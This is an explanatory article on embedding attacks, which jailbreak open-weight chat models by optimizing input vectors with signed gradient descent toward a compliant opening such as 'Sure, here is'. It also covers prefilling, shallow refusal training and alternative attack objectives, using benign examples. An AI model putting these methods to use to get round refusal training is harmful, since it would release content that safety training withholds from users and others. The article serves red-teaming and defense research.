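# Jailbreaking chat models by optimizing their input embeddings

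## Tokens, embedding vectors and the access the attack needs

An embedding attack is a method of making a chat model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. A language model first turns each piece of its prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding vector. The attacker leaves the model's weights (the billions of numbers fixed by training) unchanged and adjusts these vectors using gradient descent. This procedure repeatedly works out which small change to each number would bring the model closer to starting a compliant answer, then makes that change. The attacker needs a copy of the model that they can run and inspect, so the attack applies to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers also use the attack to find out what a model will still produce under the worst possible input.

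### From a sentence to a probability

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. It might cut the harmless request "Suggest a name for a grey kitten." into nine tokens: "Suggest", "a", "name", "for", "a", "grey", "kit", "ten" and the full stop. It then replaces each token with its number in the list. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 family, gives a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088, some of which exist only to mark up the format of a chat.

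A token's number is an arbitrary label, so the model needs something better to calculate with. It keeps a table, the embedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's number picks out its row. That row is the embedding vector. In the smallest of the three models in the Llama 3 report, with 8 billion weights, each row holds 4,096 numbers, which makes the whole matrix about 524 million numbers, all of them learned in training. In matrix notation, token $i$ of the prompt is a "one-hot" vector $t_i$, a string of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary, and the lookup is a multiplication:

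$$e_i = t_i E, \qquad t_i \in \{0,1\}^{V}, \quad E \in \mathbb{R}^{V \times D}$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $D$ is the length of each row of $E$. The single 1 selects one row of $E$. Our nine tokens become a 9 × 4,096 matrix, in which both occurrences of "a" have the same row.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation from a company whose software many people use to run open-weight models, explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, and that a conversation is a way of formatting that sequence. In practice, a chat template wraps the kitten request in control tokens that mark where the user's message starts and stops. The template may also put a system message with general instructions in front, and in many models it adds a few tokens at the end that open the assistant's turn. Without those last tokens, the model may continue the user's message instead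 of answering it. Even chat models tuned from the same base model can use different markers, as two examples in the documentation show.

The model's layers then process the grid of vectors and output, for every token in the vocabulary, an estimated probability that it comes next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, the probability of token $n+1$ given the $n$ tokens before it. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

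The layers after the lookup receive $n$ vectors of length $D$, not token numbers, and they can compute with whatever values those vectors contain. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, the documentation for the widely used model-serving program vLLM, notes that the vectors usually come from the lookup, but that the model can also process vectors that match nothing in its vocabulary. For example, the vector halfway between the rows for "grey" and "name" belongs to no token, but the model will still compute next-token probabilities from it.

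Each token of text can therefore take one of 128,000 positions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, while someone who can supply vectors directly can use any point in that space. The number of extra points matters less than the ability to move between them gradually. Twenty tokens already allow about $10^{102}$ different texts, far more than anyone could try, but a writer can only swap one token for another, not move it slightly in a useful direction. A vector can move by any amount, however small, and the output probabilities shift smoothly in response. Zou and colleagues give this as the reason that continuous optimization applies directly to embedding vectors. A soft prompt is a block of freely chosen vectors added to the input, which need not match any token. Images are also continuous inputs, so Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal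 LLMs*, could optimize a single image to push several models towards a compliant opening.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

A model trained only on internet text has no particular tendency to refuse requests, so developers add one with further training. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual stages: instruction tuning, which trains the model on tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers it towards answers that human raters prefer. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), when this training includes suitable safety data, it often leaves the model with a refusal mechanism, by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. The part of training that produces this mechanism is called refusal training. It changes the model's next-token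 probabilities so that, after a harmful request, an apology is a likely opening and "Sure, here is" is an unlikely one. An embedding attack aims to make the compliant opening more likely than the apology.

Mazeika and colleagues distinguish defenses of this type, which alter the model itself, from defenses around the model, such as input and output filters. When they wrote, filtering was the most widely used defense in deployed products. But anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine can leave the filter out, so open-weight models have to rely mostly on refusal training.

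A jailbreak is an input that gets round it. The early ones were prose: Carlini and colleagues recall users who told ChatGPT that they were researchers studying the harms of language models and needed test cases of what a model should not say. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the task in general form. Given a harmful goal $G$, the attacker must

$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^{*} \ \text{ such that } \ \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}$$

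where $\mathcal{T}^{*}$ is the set of all token sequences of any length, and JUDGE is whatever rule decides that the response meets the goal.

An embedding attack drops the condition $P \in \mathcal{T}^{*}$ and searches over all grids of vectors. These include the vectors of every ordinary prompt, and so of every text jailbreak, but most of them correspond to no text. A model that resisted every possible vector input would also resist every text input, but one that reliably refused whatever anyone typed might still comply when given vectors that nobody could type. A successful attack therefore shows that the model can still produce the content and that some input brings it out. It doesn't show whether any text would do the same.

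### What the attacker must be able to do

The attacker must be able to run the model, compute gradients through it (working backwards from the output probabilities to find how each number in the input affects them), and feed in their own vectors in place of those from the embedding matrix. As Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) stress in *Soft Prompt Threats*, a downloaded copy of an open-weight model provides all three, since the adversary has the weights and every intermediate value, and can do the work on consumer hardware. The attacker is also free of the chat template, and can change any part of the sequence rather than only the text between the template's markers, which is all that a user of an online chatbot controls. They can even write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue. This is called prefilling, and Hugging Face documents it as an ordinary feature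 for getting replies in a fixed format.

An attacker with this access could also change the weights, training the model to stop refusing. Schwinn and colleagues therefore compare their embedding attacks with fine-tuning as well as with text attacks.

An attacker who can supply embedding vectors directly can jailbreak a model without taking gradients. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and Sirri (2026) add independent random noise to a prompt's embedding vectors, without any optimization, and draw new noise if the model refuses. With enough draws, they got unsafe responses to every prompt in their test set from every model they tried. Their procedure differs from the embedding attack proper, which steers the vectors towards a target, but it shows that letting users supply vectors is a weakness by itself.

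An attacker cannot submit optimized vectors to a service that accepts only text. The provider's tokenizer converts the text to token numbers, and the provider's embedding matrix converts each number to one of its rows, so no other vector can reach the model. Zou and colleagues note that optimized vectors typically have no corresponding tokens, so the attacker cannot convert them back into text either. Vectors found on an open-weight model also would not carry over directly to another model, since different models have different embedding spaces. Accepting only text blocks just this direct route. Schwinn and colleagues also had an attacked open-weight model write jailbreaks in plain text, which anybody can paste into a chat window.

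Some servers do accept embedding vectors. vLLM can take them over a network if the operator enables the feature, but its documentation advises enabling it only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. Limiting access also helps prevent embedding attacks. If a host serves an open-weight model with this feature enabled, an attacker could optimize the vectors on an identical copy of the model and send the result to the host.

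### Where the idea came from

The attack joins two older lines of work. One began with image classifiers. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that an algorithm could find changes to a picture that were too small for a person to notice but made a neural network misclassify it. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and a decade of proposed defenses mostly failed under closer testing. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) retells this history as a warning to people working on chat models. Researchers also applied the method to language by perturbing the word embeddings of BERT-style models, an earlier family of text models, but they did so mainly during training to improve the models' performance.

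Soft prompts were also developed for a benign purpose. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) used them to adapt one large model to many tasks without tuning a separate copy for each. The method freezes all the model's weights, places a few free vectors in front of the embedded input, and trains only those vectors to make the correct answers more probable. For a model with 11 billion weights, a five-token soft prompt has 20,480 numbers per task, compared with 11 billion for a separately tuned copy. At that model size, a 100-token soft prompt matched full tuning on a standard set of language tasks. Lester and colleagues found the learned vectors largely uninterpretable. An embedding attack uses nearly the same method but trains the vectors towards a different target.

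In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues tested whether chat models could withstand adversarial examples. The best text attacks of the time almost always failed against Vicuna, a chat model with safety tuning, even when they could use thirty tokens. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, they built test cases on the older model GPT-2 for which a brute-force search had already found a working input. The stronger of the two attacks missed it in nearly nine cases out of ten, which showed that the attacks were weak. Attacks through images succeeded every time against the multimodal models they tried, under a lenient rule that only checked whether the output contained a chosen toxic phrase.

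Those models translate an encoded picture into vectors in the language model's embedding space. The image result therefore proved that some vectors in that space make a safety-trained language model misbehave. Mini GPT-4 is the clearest case, because its builders kept Vicuna's weights frozen while they attached the image encoder. Carlini and colleagues then conjectured that better text attacks would also work.

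The conjecture held up within weeks. In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist token swaps in a suffix and then tests them. It found suffixes of real tokens that worked on open-weight models and on several commercial ones. The paper also briefly mentions embedding attacks. Zou and colleagues found building one over soft prompts "a relatively trivial process", but they set the idea aside because the result does not convert back to text and public interfaces do not accept vectors.

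In October 2023, Schwinn and colleagues published the first paper to present embedding attacks on chat models as a threat in their own right. They answered the objection about public interfaces by arguing that much harm doesn't require one. Someone who wants to mass-produce misinformation, or run many fake accounts that reply to real users, can generate the text on their own computer. The full study followed in 2024, in two versions that use different models, test requests and measures of success. The preprint, from February 2024, tests models of the Llama 2 generation and counts successes mainly by checking responses for refusal phrases. The version published at the NeurIPS conference adds Llama 3 and two models with a special defense, and uses a second language model to judge whether each response is harmful. Both versions argue that the threat is urgent because open-weight models were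 improving. The preprint cites one that ranked seventh on a popular public leaderboard in January 2024, and the conference version cites another that ranked sixth that May.

*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) says that the large majority of attacks with full model access still search for tokens. Its own method instead adjusts the vectors of the words already in the user's prompt, without adding anything after them.

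Most of the results in this field refer to one of three lists of test requests:

- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow.
- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviors, of which 200 are "standard" ones, plain requests with no accompanying document or image.
- JailbreakBench, from Chao and colleagues, pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, to catch models that refuse too much, and takes 45 of the harmful ones from earlier collections, AdvBench and HarmBench among them.

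## The objective of making a compliant opening likely

Gradient descent needs a single number to reduce. The attacker wants a full answer to the request, but many different answers would do, and the attacker has none of them at the start. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal objective as the total probability of every response that would satisfy the request, and notes that there are far too many such responses to add up. Attackers therefore aim for a short compliant opening such as "Sure, here is", usually followed by a restatement of the request. This opening, called the affirmative target, contains nothing the attacker doesn't already know.

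In a harmless example from the NeurIPS version of *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues attacked a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Without the attack, the model said Harry's two best friends were Sarah and Tom. The target responses used in the attack contained an agreement to answer but not the answer itself. Under attack, the model opened with "Certainly", wrote "Harry's two best friends are" twice in a row, and then named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger.

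### The loss

Let $x$ be the request, $e$ the attacked vectors and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the tokens of the target. The probability that the model writes the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign makes smaller values better for the attacker:

$$\mathcal{L}(e) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p\,(y_j \mid x, e, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

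This is the cross-entropy loss, which developers also use to train language models. Training reduces the loss by changing the model's weights, but here only $e$ changes. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to write the target.

To compute the loss, the attacker places the target's tokens after the prompt, runs the model and reads off the probability of each target token at its position. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model scores the fifth token as if it had already written the first four, even if it would have begun with an apology on its own. Because one pass scores every target token, the attacker doesn't need to generate any text while optimizing.

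Suppose developers had trained a model to refuse to name kittens, and the target is "Sure, here is a name for it", which is eight tokens if the comma counts as one. Before the attack, the model gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.0001, because an apology is much more likely. Once "Sure" is in place, the rest is ordinary English, so let each of the other seven tokens have a probability of 0.9. The table shows the loss, calculated with natural logarithms, before the attack and after it has raised the probability of "Sure" to 0.8 without changing the others.

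| | Probability of first token | Loss from first token | Loss from other seven | Total loss | Probability of whole target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.74 | 9.95 | 0.005% |
| After | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 38% |

The token "Sure" accounts for over nine-tenths of the starting loss and has the largest influence on how the vectors change. A model gives each candidate token a raw score before it converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a target token's own score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. At the start, this slope is almost −1 for "Sure" and −0.1 for each of the other target tokens.

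Because of teacher forcing, the total can be low even if the model would not write the compliant opening. If the attack had raised "Sure" to only 0.4 but the other seven tokens to 0.99, the total would be 0.99, about the same as in the second row. But if the first word of an apology had a probability of 0.5, software that always picks the likeliest token would write the apology, and the other seven probabilities, which assume that the reply began with "Sure", would not apply. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that blamed this problem, known as exposure bias, for the failure of attacks with a low loss.

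Conversely, *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* notes that an attack can succeed without the target appearing in the answer, as long as the model supplies what the user requested.

### Why the opening carries the rest of the answer

The attack optimizes only for the opening of the response, so it depends on the model continuing in the same way. In October 2023, Schwinn and colleagues wrote that a model which starts an affirmative response tends to stay in that "mode". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to refusal training changing a model's behavior mainly over the first few tokens of its answer.

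Qi and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B started 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases. The base version, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they prefilled the base model's answers with a refusal opening, that share fell to 2.1% with the most effective of the five openings they tried. So the base model could already continue a refusal from its opening words, and refusal training could get most of its effect just by making those words likely.

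To test whether refusal training had worked this way, Qi and colleagues gave both versions the same prewritten harmful answers and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. The probabilities differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that. When they prefilled the chat model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

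They also describe an extreme case, similar to the kitten example, in which refusal training pushes the first token of a harmful answer down to probability zero but leaves every later token at probability one. The whole answer then has probability zero, so the model looks safe, but an attack on the first token is enough to bring the answer back.

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin by helping and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, almost none of those answers start harmfully, so it is rarely trained to recover from a harmful start. They tested this by training the Llama 2 chat model further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal partway through. The success rate of five-token prefilling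 fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of GCG, which optimizes for the same kind of affirmative opening, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. This is good evidence that the objective exploits shallow refusal training, though nearly a fifth of the GCG attacks still worked on the retrained model.

Those experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, but the weakness has lasted. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, still drew harmful answers from every open-weight model they tested by forcing its opening words. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, resisted generic openings, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with a standard one that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Averaged over three models,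 the staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, so refusal training can evidently affect later parts of an answer than it usually does.

Researchers have since proposed two reasons why refusal training usually affects mainly the first few tokens of a response. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute this to a language model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun. In the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the probability of the next token in a prewritten answer rose sharply after the first few positions, for refusals and harmful answers alike. A token that is already likely produces only a small gradient, so refusal training mostly changes the start of a refusal. The arithmetic is the same as in the kitten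 example, except that here the developers are doing the optimizing. Their proof describes an idealized case, because it assumes that later tokens are almost certain, whereas the measured probabilities were around 0.5. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead argues that an early token affects the prediction of every later one, so it collects gradient from many more terms of the loss than a late token does.

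Lyu and colleagues also show that the first few tokens are not the only weak point. When they inserted a short compliant phrase at a random position inside a refusal and let the model continue, the model could switch to a harmful answer even after many tokens of refusing. This suggests that "shallow" is an incomplete description, because the model tends to continue in the direction of the most recent text, wherever that text appears. The affirmative target uses this tendency at the start of the answer, where the attacker has the least refusal text to overcome.

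*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also limits the claim. It inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, and trained a linear classifier on the model's internal values at those tokens. The classifier could tell whether the answer was harmful, and did so more easily the longer the answer had run. The signal was much weaker at the answer's own tokens. The model therefore has information that a long answer is harmful but keeps writing it, so the shallowness lies in how the model uses that information.

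*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment and then a decision before it replies. Training changed this model's probabilities throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, instead of at the first few tokens. Overwriting the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, so there is still a single influential point. But it comes later in the output, and an ordinary affirmative target would not be aimed at it.

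### When a low loss gives a poor answer

The loss covers only the opening, so reducing it does not guarantee more of what the attacker wants. In the NeurIPS version, Schwinn and colleagues ran a universal attack (one set of vectors for many requests) on Llama 2, sorted the responses by the attack's loss, and counted the toxic ones at each level. The number of toxic responses was considerably higher at lower losses. They counted a response as toxic if the classifier toxic-bert scored it above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a low threshold. They also reported counts rather than shares, so some of the difference could arise because more responses had a low loss.

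Zhu and colleagues found a much weaker link. They ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 and labeled every response by hand, counting it as a success only if it was complete, on topic and realistic. As the loss fell, outright refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful answers took their place, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Failures were still frequent when they prefilled the target, which amounts to a loss of zero, so a weak optimizer can't be the whole explanation.

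The two findings are compatible. Toxic-bert rates the language of a response, so a model that stops apologizing and starts writing hostile text will score higher even if the text is useless. Zhu and colleagues required a useful answer. Three of their four models were also newer than Llama 2, and the newer ones more often began with the target and then failed to give such an answer. A lower loss seems to get the attacker past the refusal, but to predict much less about the rest of the response.

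In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used GCG to find a suffix that gave Gemma 1.1 7B a better than 60% chance of writing the target, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. They call the affirmative objective inconsistent, meaning that improving it doesn't necessarily make the attack stronger. An attack can also succeed without continuing to make the target more likely. In one of their own attacks on Llama 3 8B, which used a different objective, the loss on the affirmative target fell for a few steps and then rose again after the model's most likely answer had become harmful.

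The bad answers take several forms:

- **Repetition.** In the October 2023 experiments, the model sometimes left the target behind and repeated one phrase over and over. Schwinn and colleagues suggested adding a term to the loss that penalizes improbable text. In the NeurIPS version, they report that starting the attack from a string of identical characters often made the model repeat that character in its output.
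- **Drift.** *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* describes an answer that promised something dangerous and then listed flour, water, salt and baking soda. In another, the model turned a request for a working program into a screenplay.
- **Late refusal.** The model writes the compliant opening, sometimes with a title or the start of a list, and then adds a disclaimer or declines to go on.

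An attack can also fit its target too closely. In the Harry Potter experiment, individual attacks that changed one vector recovered 25.5% of the answers, while those that changed twenty recovered 20%. Schwinn and colleagues suspect that changing more vectors makes it easier to produce the exact opening without bringing out the knowledge behind it. The test had only 55 questions, so the difference is 14 answers against 11, which is too small to confirm this. Universal attacks did better than individual ones at every number of vectors, which fits the same explanation because one shared set of vectors can't adapt as closely to any particular target.

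### Objectives that look past the opening

One repair keeps the idea of a target but chooses it more carefully. Zhu and colleagues object to the standard target on two grounds. It is misspecified, since many responses that begin with it are useless, and it is overconstrained, since it demands the same wording from every model, including models that rarely begin an answer that way. Their method picks openings for each model and request using two criteria: the model should tend to give a complete and faithful answer after the opening, and the opening should be fairly likely before the attack starts. The attack can also aim for any one of a set $Y$ of such openings:

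$$\min_{P} \; -\log \sum_{y \in Y} p\,(y \mid P)$$

Here $P$ is the attack prompt. The sum is inside the logarithm, so the loss is low if any one opening is likely, even if the others are improbable. On Llama 3 8B, this loss raised GCG's success rate from 16% to 70% with a 40-token suffix. Zhu and colleagues used the same judge model to choose the openings and score the results, which could bias the results in the method's favor, but they found similar relative gains with three other judges.

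They tested the method only on attacks that search for text. Embedding attacks have less trouble reaching an awkward target. In October 2023, Schwinn and colleagues used one to trigger the affirmative response on every AdvBench request they gave Llama 2. Embedding attacks would therefore probably gain less from openings that are easy to reach, but they could still benefit from openings that lead to better answers.

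*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* applies a related idea directly to embedding vectors. When an attack fails, the method starts again with a longer target that includes the beginning of the answer's structure, so that the model continues past the point where it would otherwise stall. The success rate rose with each round on all four models tested. But each round also gave the failed requests another try, so the longer targets may not explain all of the gain.

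Geisler and colleagues go further and drop the fixed target as the measure of success. Their objective is the expected harmfulness of the model's own answers, as scored by a judge model:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\big[\,R(y)\,\big]$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked input, $y$ an answer that the model might give to it, and $R(y)$ the judge's score between 0 and 1. An attacker can't simply compute a gradient through this, because sampling an answer means picking tokens one by one, and a pick doesn't change smoothly. REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, avoids the problem by weighting the gradient of each sampled answer's log-probability by its score. To reduce noise, Geisler and colleagues first subtract the average score of the other samples:

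$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big( R(y^{(i)}) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y^{(j)}) \Big)\, \nabla_{\tilde{x}} \log p\,(y^{(i)} \mid \tilde{x})$$

Suppose three sampled answers score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30, so the attack makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. The log-probability of an answer is its cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. The affirmative objective is the special case in which the only "sample" is always the target, with a score of 1.

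At the start of an attack, nearly every sampled answer is a refusal, so the samples give little information about how to elicit a harmful answer. Geisler and colleagues therefore include the affirmative target among the samples as a starting point, and add the most probable harmful answer once the model has produced one. They tested the new objective on the 200 standard HarmBench requests. With GCG as the search method, it raised the success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. On a version of Llama 3 with a defense called circuit breaking, the affirmative objective succeeded on 2% of requests and the new one on 23%, so testing with only the affirmative objective would have made that model seem much safer than it was.

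Errors in the judge carry over to the new objective, because the attack optimizes for whatever the judge scores highly. In the GCG experiments, the same HarmBench judge guided the attack and graded the results, so part of the improvement could come from answers that the judge overrates. Geisler and colleagues also ran a second search method, guided by a different judge. There, the new objective raised the success rate from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2 7B. The improvement is therefore not limited to one judge, but its size depends on the model and the search method.

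## The gradient step

An embedding attack lowers the loss by repeating one short cycle. Suppose that, in the kitten example, the attacker places five free vectors after the request and then the eight tokens of the target. Each iteration has four stages:

1. In the forward pass, the model processes the whole sequence and gives a probability for each target token.
2. The attacker combines these probabilities into the cross-entropy loss, which starts at 9.95 in the kitten example.
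3. In the backward pass, the software works back through the layers from the loss to the five vectors. This produces the gradient, which has one entry for each of the 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers in the vectors. An entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly.
4. The attacker moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again from the new vectors.

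The weights stay fixed, so the attack needs gradients only for the input vectors. It has to recompute the gradient at each step because the gradient depends on the vectors' current values, which change with every update.

In both versions of their 2024 study, Schwinn and colleagues use this rule for the fourth stage:

$$e^{t+1} = e^{t} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_{e}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x \,\|\, e^{t}),\, y\big)\Big)$$

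Here $e^t$ denotes the attacked vectors after $t$ iterations, $x$ is the embedded request, and $\|$ joins the two end to end. $F$ is the model, $y$ the target, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, $\nabla_e$ the gradient with respect to the attacked vectors, and $\alpha$ a small positive step size. The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Every number in the vectors therefore moves by exactly $\alpha$, unless its gradient is zero. Plain gradient descent leaves out the sign function, so each number moves in proportion to its gradient. The table compares the two for a step size of 0.001.

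| Gradient entry | Change under the signed rule | Change under plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.001 | −0.0003 |
| 0.02 | −0.001 | −0.00002 |
| −0.0001 | +0.001 | +0.0000001 |

The October 2023 paper by Schwinn and colleagues prints the rule with a plus sign, although it also says that the attack minimizes the loss. This is almost certainly a misprint, because with a plus, each step would make the target less likely. The plus sign may come from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced the signed step to make image classifiers fail. That attack adds the sign of the gradient to raise the loss on the correct label. An embedding attack subtracts it to lower the loss on the text the attacker wants the model to write.

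### Why keep only the sign

Let $g_i$ be the entries of the gradient, and let $\delta_i$ be a small change to each number. To first order, meaning that the loss is treated as a straight slope near the current point, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(e + \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Putting each kind of step into this formula gives the expected drop in the loss:

$$\text{signed: } \; \alpha \sum_i |g_i| \qquad\qquad \text{plain: } \; \alpha \sum_i g_i^2$$

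For one vector of 4,096 numbers, where every gradient entry has size 0.01 and the step size is 0.001, the signed step lowers the loss by about 0.041 and the plain step by about 0.00041. The plain step's reduction is a hundred times smaller because it is proportional to the square of each gradient entry rather than to its size.

The signed step does better in this comparison because it moves each number a hundred times as far as the plain step. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 would make the same move, but that step size would suit only gradients of this magnitude. If every entry of the gradient shrank to 0.0001, the expected drop in loss would shrink a hundredfold for a signed step and ten-thousandfold for a plain one. Gradients do shrink during an attack. In the kitten example, the slope for the token "Sure" goes from almost −1 to −0.2 as its probability rises to 0.8. Schwinn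 and colleagues say they used the sign in 2023 because it makes the attack independent of the size of the gradient.

If no number may move by more than $\alpha$, the signed step gives the largest first-order drop in the loss, because it moves each number the full distance in its helpful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues derived their method this way, and used it to explain why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect. They changed the label that a large image classifier gave a photograph by altering each pixel value by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image can record. The limit on each input's change stays the same however many inputs there are, but the effects of the changes add up. In an embedding attack, they add up over thousands of numbers in every vector.

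The plain gradient direction is best when the step's straight-line length is limited. The signed and plain directions coincide when all the gradient's entries have the same size and differ most when a few entries dominate. Suppose one entry is 0.64 and the other 4,095 are almost zero. The signed step still moves all 4,096 numbers but lowers the loss by only about 0.00064. A plain step of the same length would move almost only the number with the large entry and lower the loss by about 0.041. Taking the sign therefore helps most when many entries contribute.

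*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that small gradient entries matter a good deal in combination. It tests defenses with embedding attacks and weakens the attacker to make the comparison informative. In one setting for Google's Gemma 2 9B, the attacker could change only 112 of the 3,584 numbers in each vector. The researchers also set every gradient entry below a threshold to zero. Without this restriction, the attacks almost always succeeded against every defense.

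### What the first-order estimate ignores

The loss is curved, so the slope changes as the vectors move. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, give a bound that includes this. With $C$ as a constant for how sharply the slope can change, the loss after a signed step is at most

$$\mathcal{L}(e^{t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_i |g_i| \;+\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,C$$

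The last term is the most that curvature can add to the loss, and it grows with the square of the step size. If $C$ is 20,000, a step size of 0.001 with the vector from the earlier example gives a first-order drop of 0.041 and a curvature term of 0.01, so the loss must fall by at least 0.031. At 0.005, the first-order drop is 0.205 but the curvature term is 0.25, so the loss could rise.

The same thing happens at a fixed step size if the gradient becomes small enough. With entries of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the expected drop is only 0.004, less than the curvature term of 0.01. A signed attack with a constant step size therefore tends not to settle at a minimum. A number already within 0.001 of its best value can jump past it, then back at the next iteration. Strict steepest descent would multiply the signed step by $\sum_i |g_i|$, so the steps would shrink with the gradient. *Clarifying Shampoo*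 (2026), a paper on optimizers for training, notes that the ordinary signed rule discards this information. An attacker can tolerate the loss of precision because the vectors only have to get the model past its refusal.

The network's response may curve unusually sharply along the direction of the signed step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network's response changed slope along different directions from an input. It found significantly more changes along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones, and concluded that this contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. The signed step still works, but one large step is riskier than the straight-line estimate suggests. An attack that takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one relies on the estimate only over short distances.

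### How the optimizers compared

Schwinn and colleagues tried several update rules before choosing this one. The preprint lists five:

- plain gradient descent;
- gradient descent with the gradient rescaled by its length;
- gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients;
- Adam, the most common optimizer for training neural networks;
- signed gradient descent.

The NeurIPS version lists the same methods without Adam. Both versions report that signed gradient descent was the most stable and that all the experiments used it. Neither gives figures for the comparison or defines "stable", so the claim explains the choice but is weak evidence that other attackers should do the same.

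Only the October 2023 paper gives a number for the effect of the sign function. In it, Schwinn and colleagues say that the attack also succeeds without the sign function but needs about ten times as many iterations. They don't say whether they chose a new step size for the version without it. If they kept the same step size, much of the gap could come from the shorter steps, as in the worked example.

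Independence from the size of the gradient can't fully explain the 2024 result either. Rescaling the gradient by its length also makes every step equally long, yet Schwinn and colleagues found that method less stable. Unlike rescaling, the signed rule moves every number by the same amount. Balles and colleagues found that signed descent beats plain descent if the curvature lies mostly along the individual coordinates and is much greater in a few directions than on average. Both conditions are common when researchers train the weights of deep networks. They would be a natural explanation for the result if they also held for the input vectors of a frozen chat model, but whether they do is an open question.

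### Updating every position at once

One backward pass gives the gradient for every attacked vector, so the attacker can move them all in the same iteration. The first-order drop in the loss is the sum of the drops from each vector. If twenty vectors each had gradient entries of size 0.01, one signed step would lower the loss by about 0.82, compared with 0.041 for one vector.

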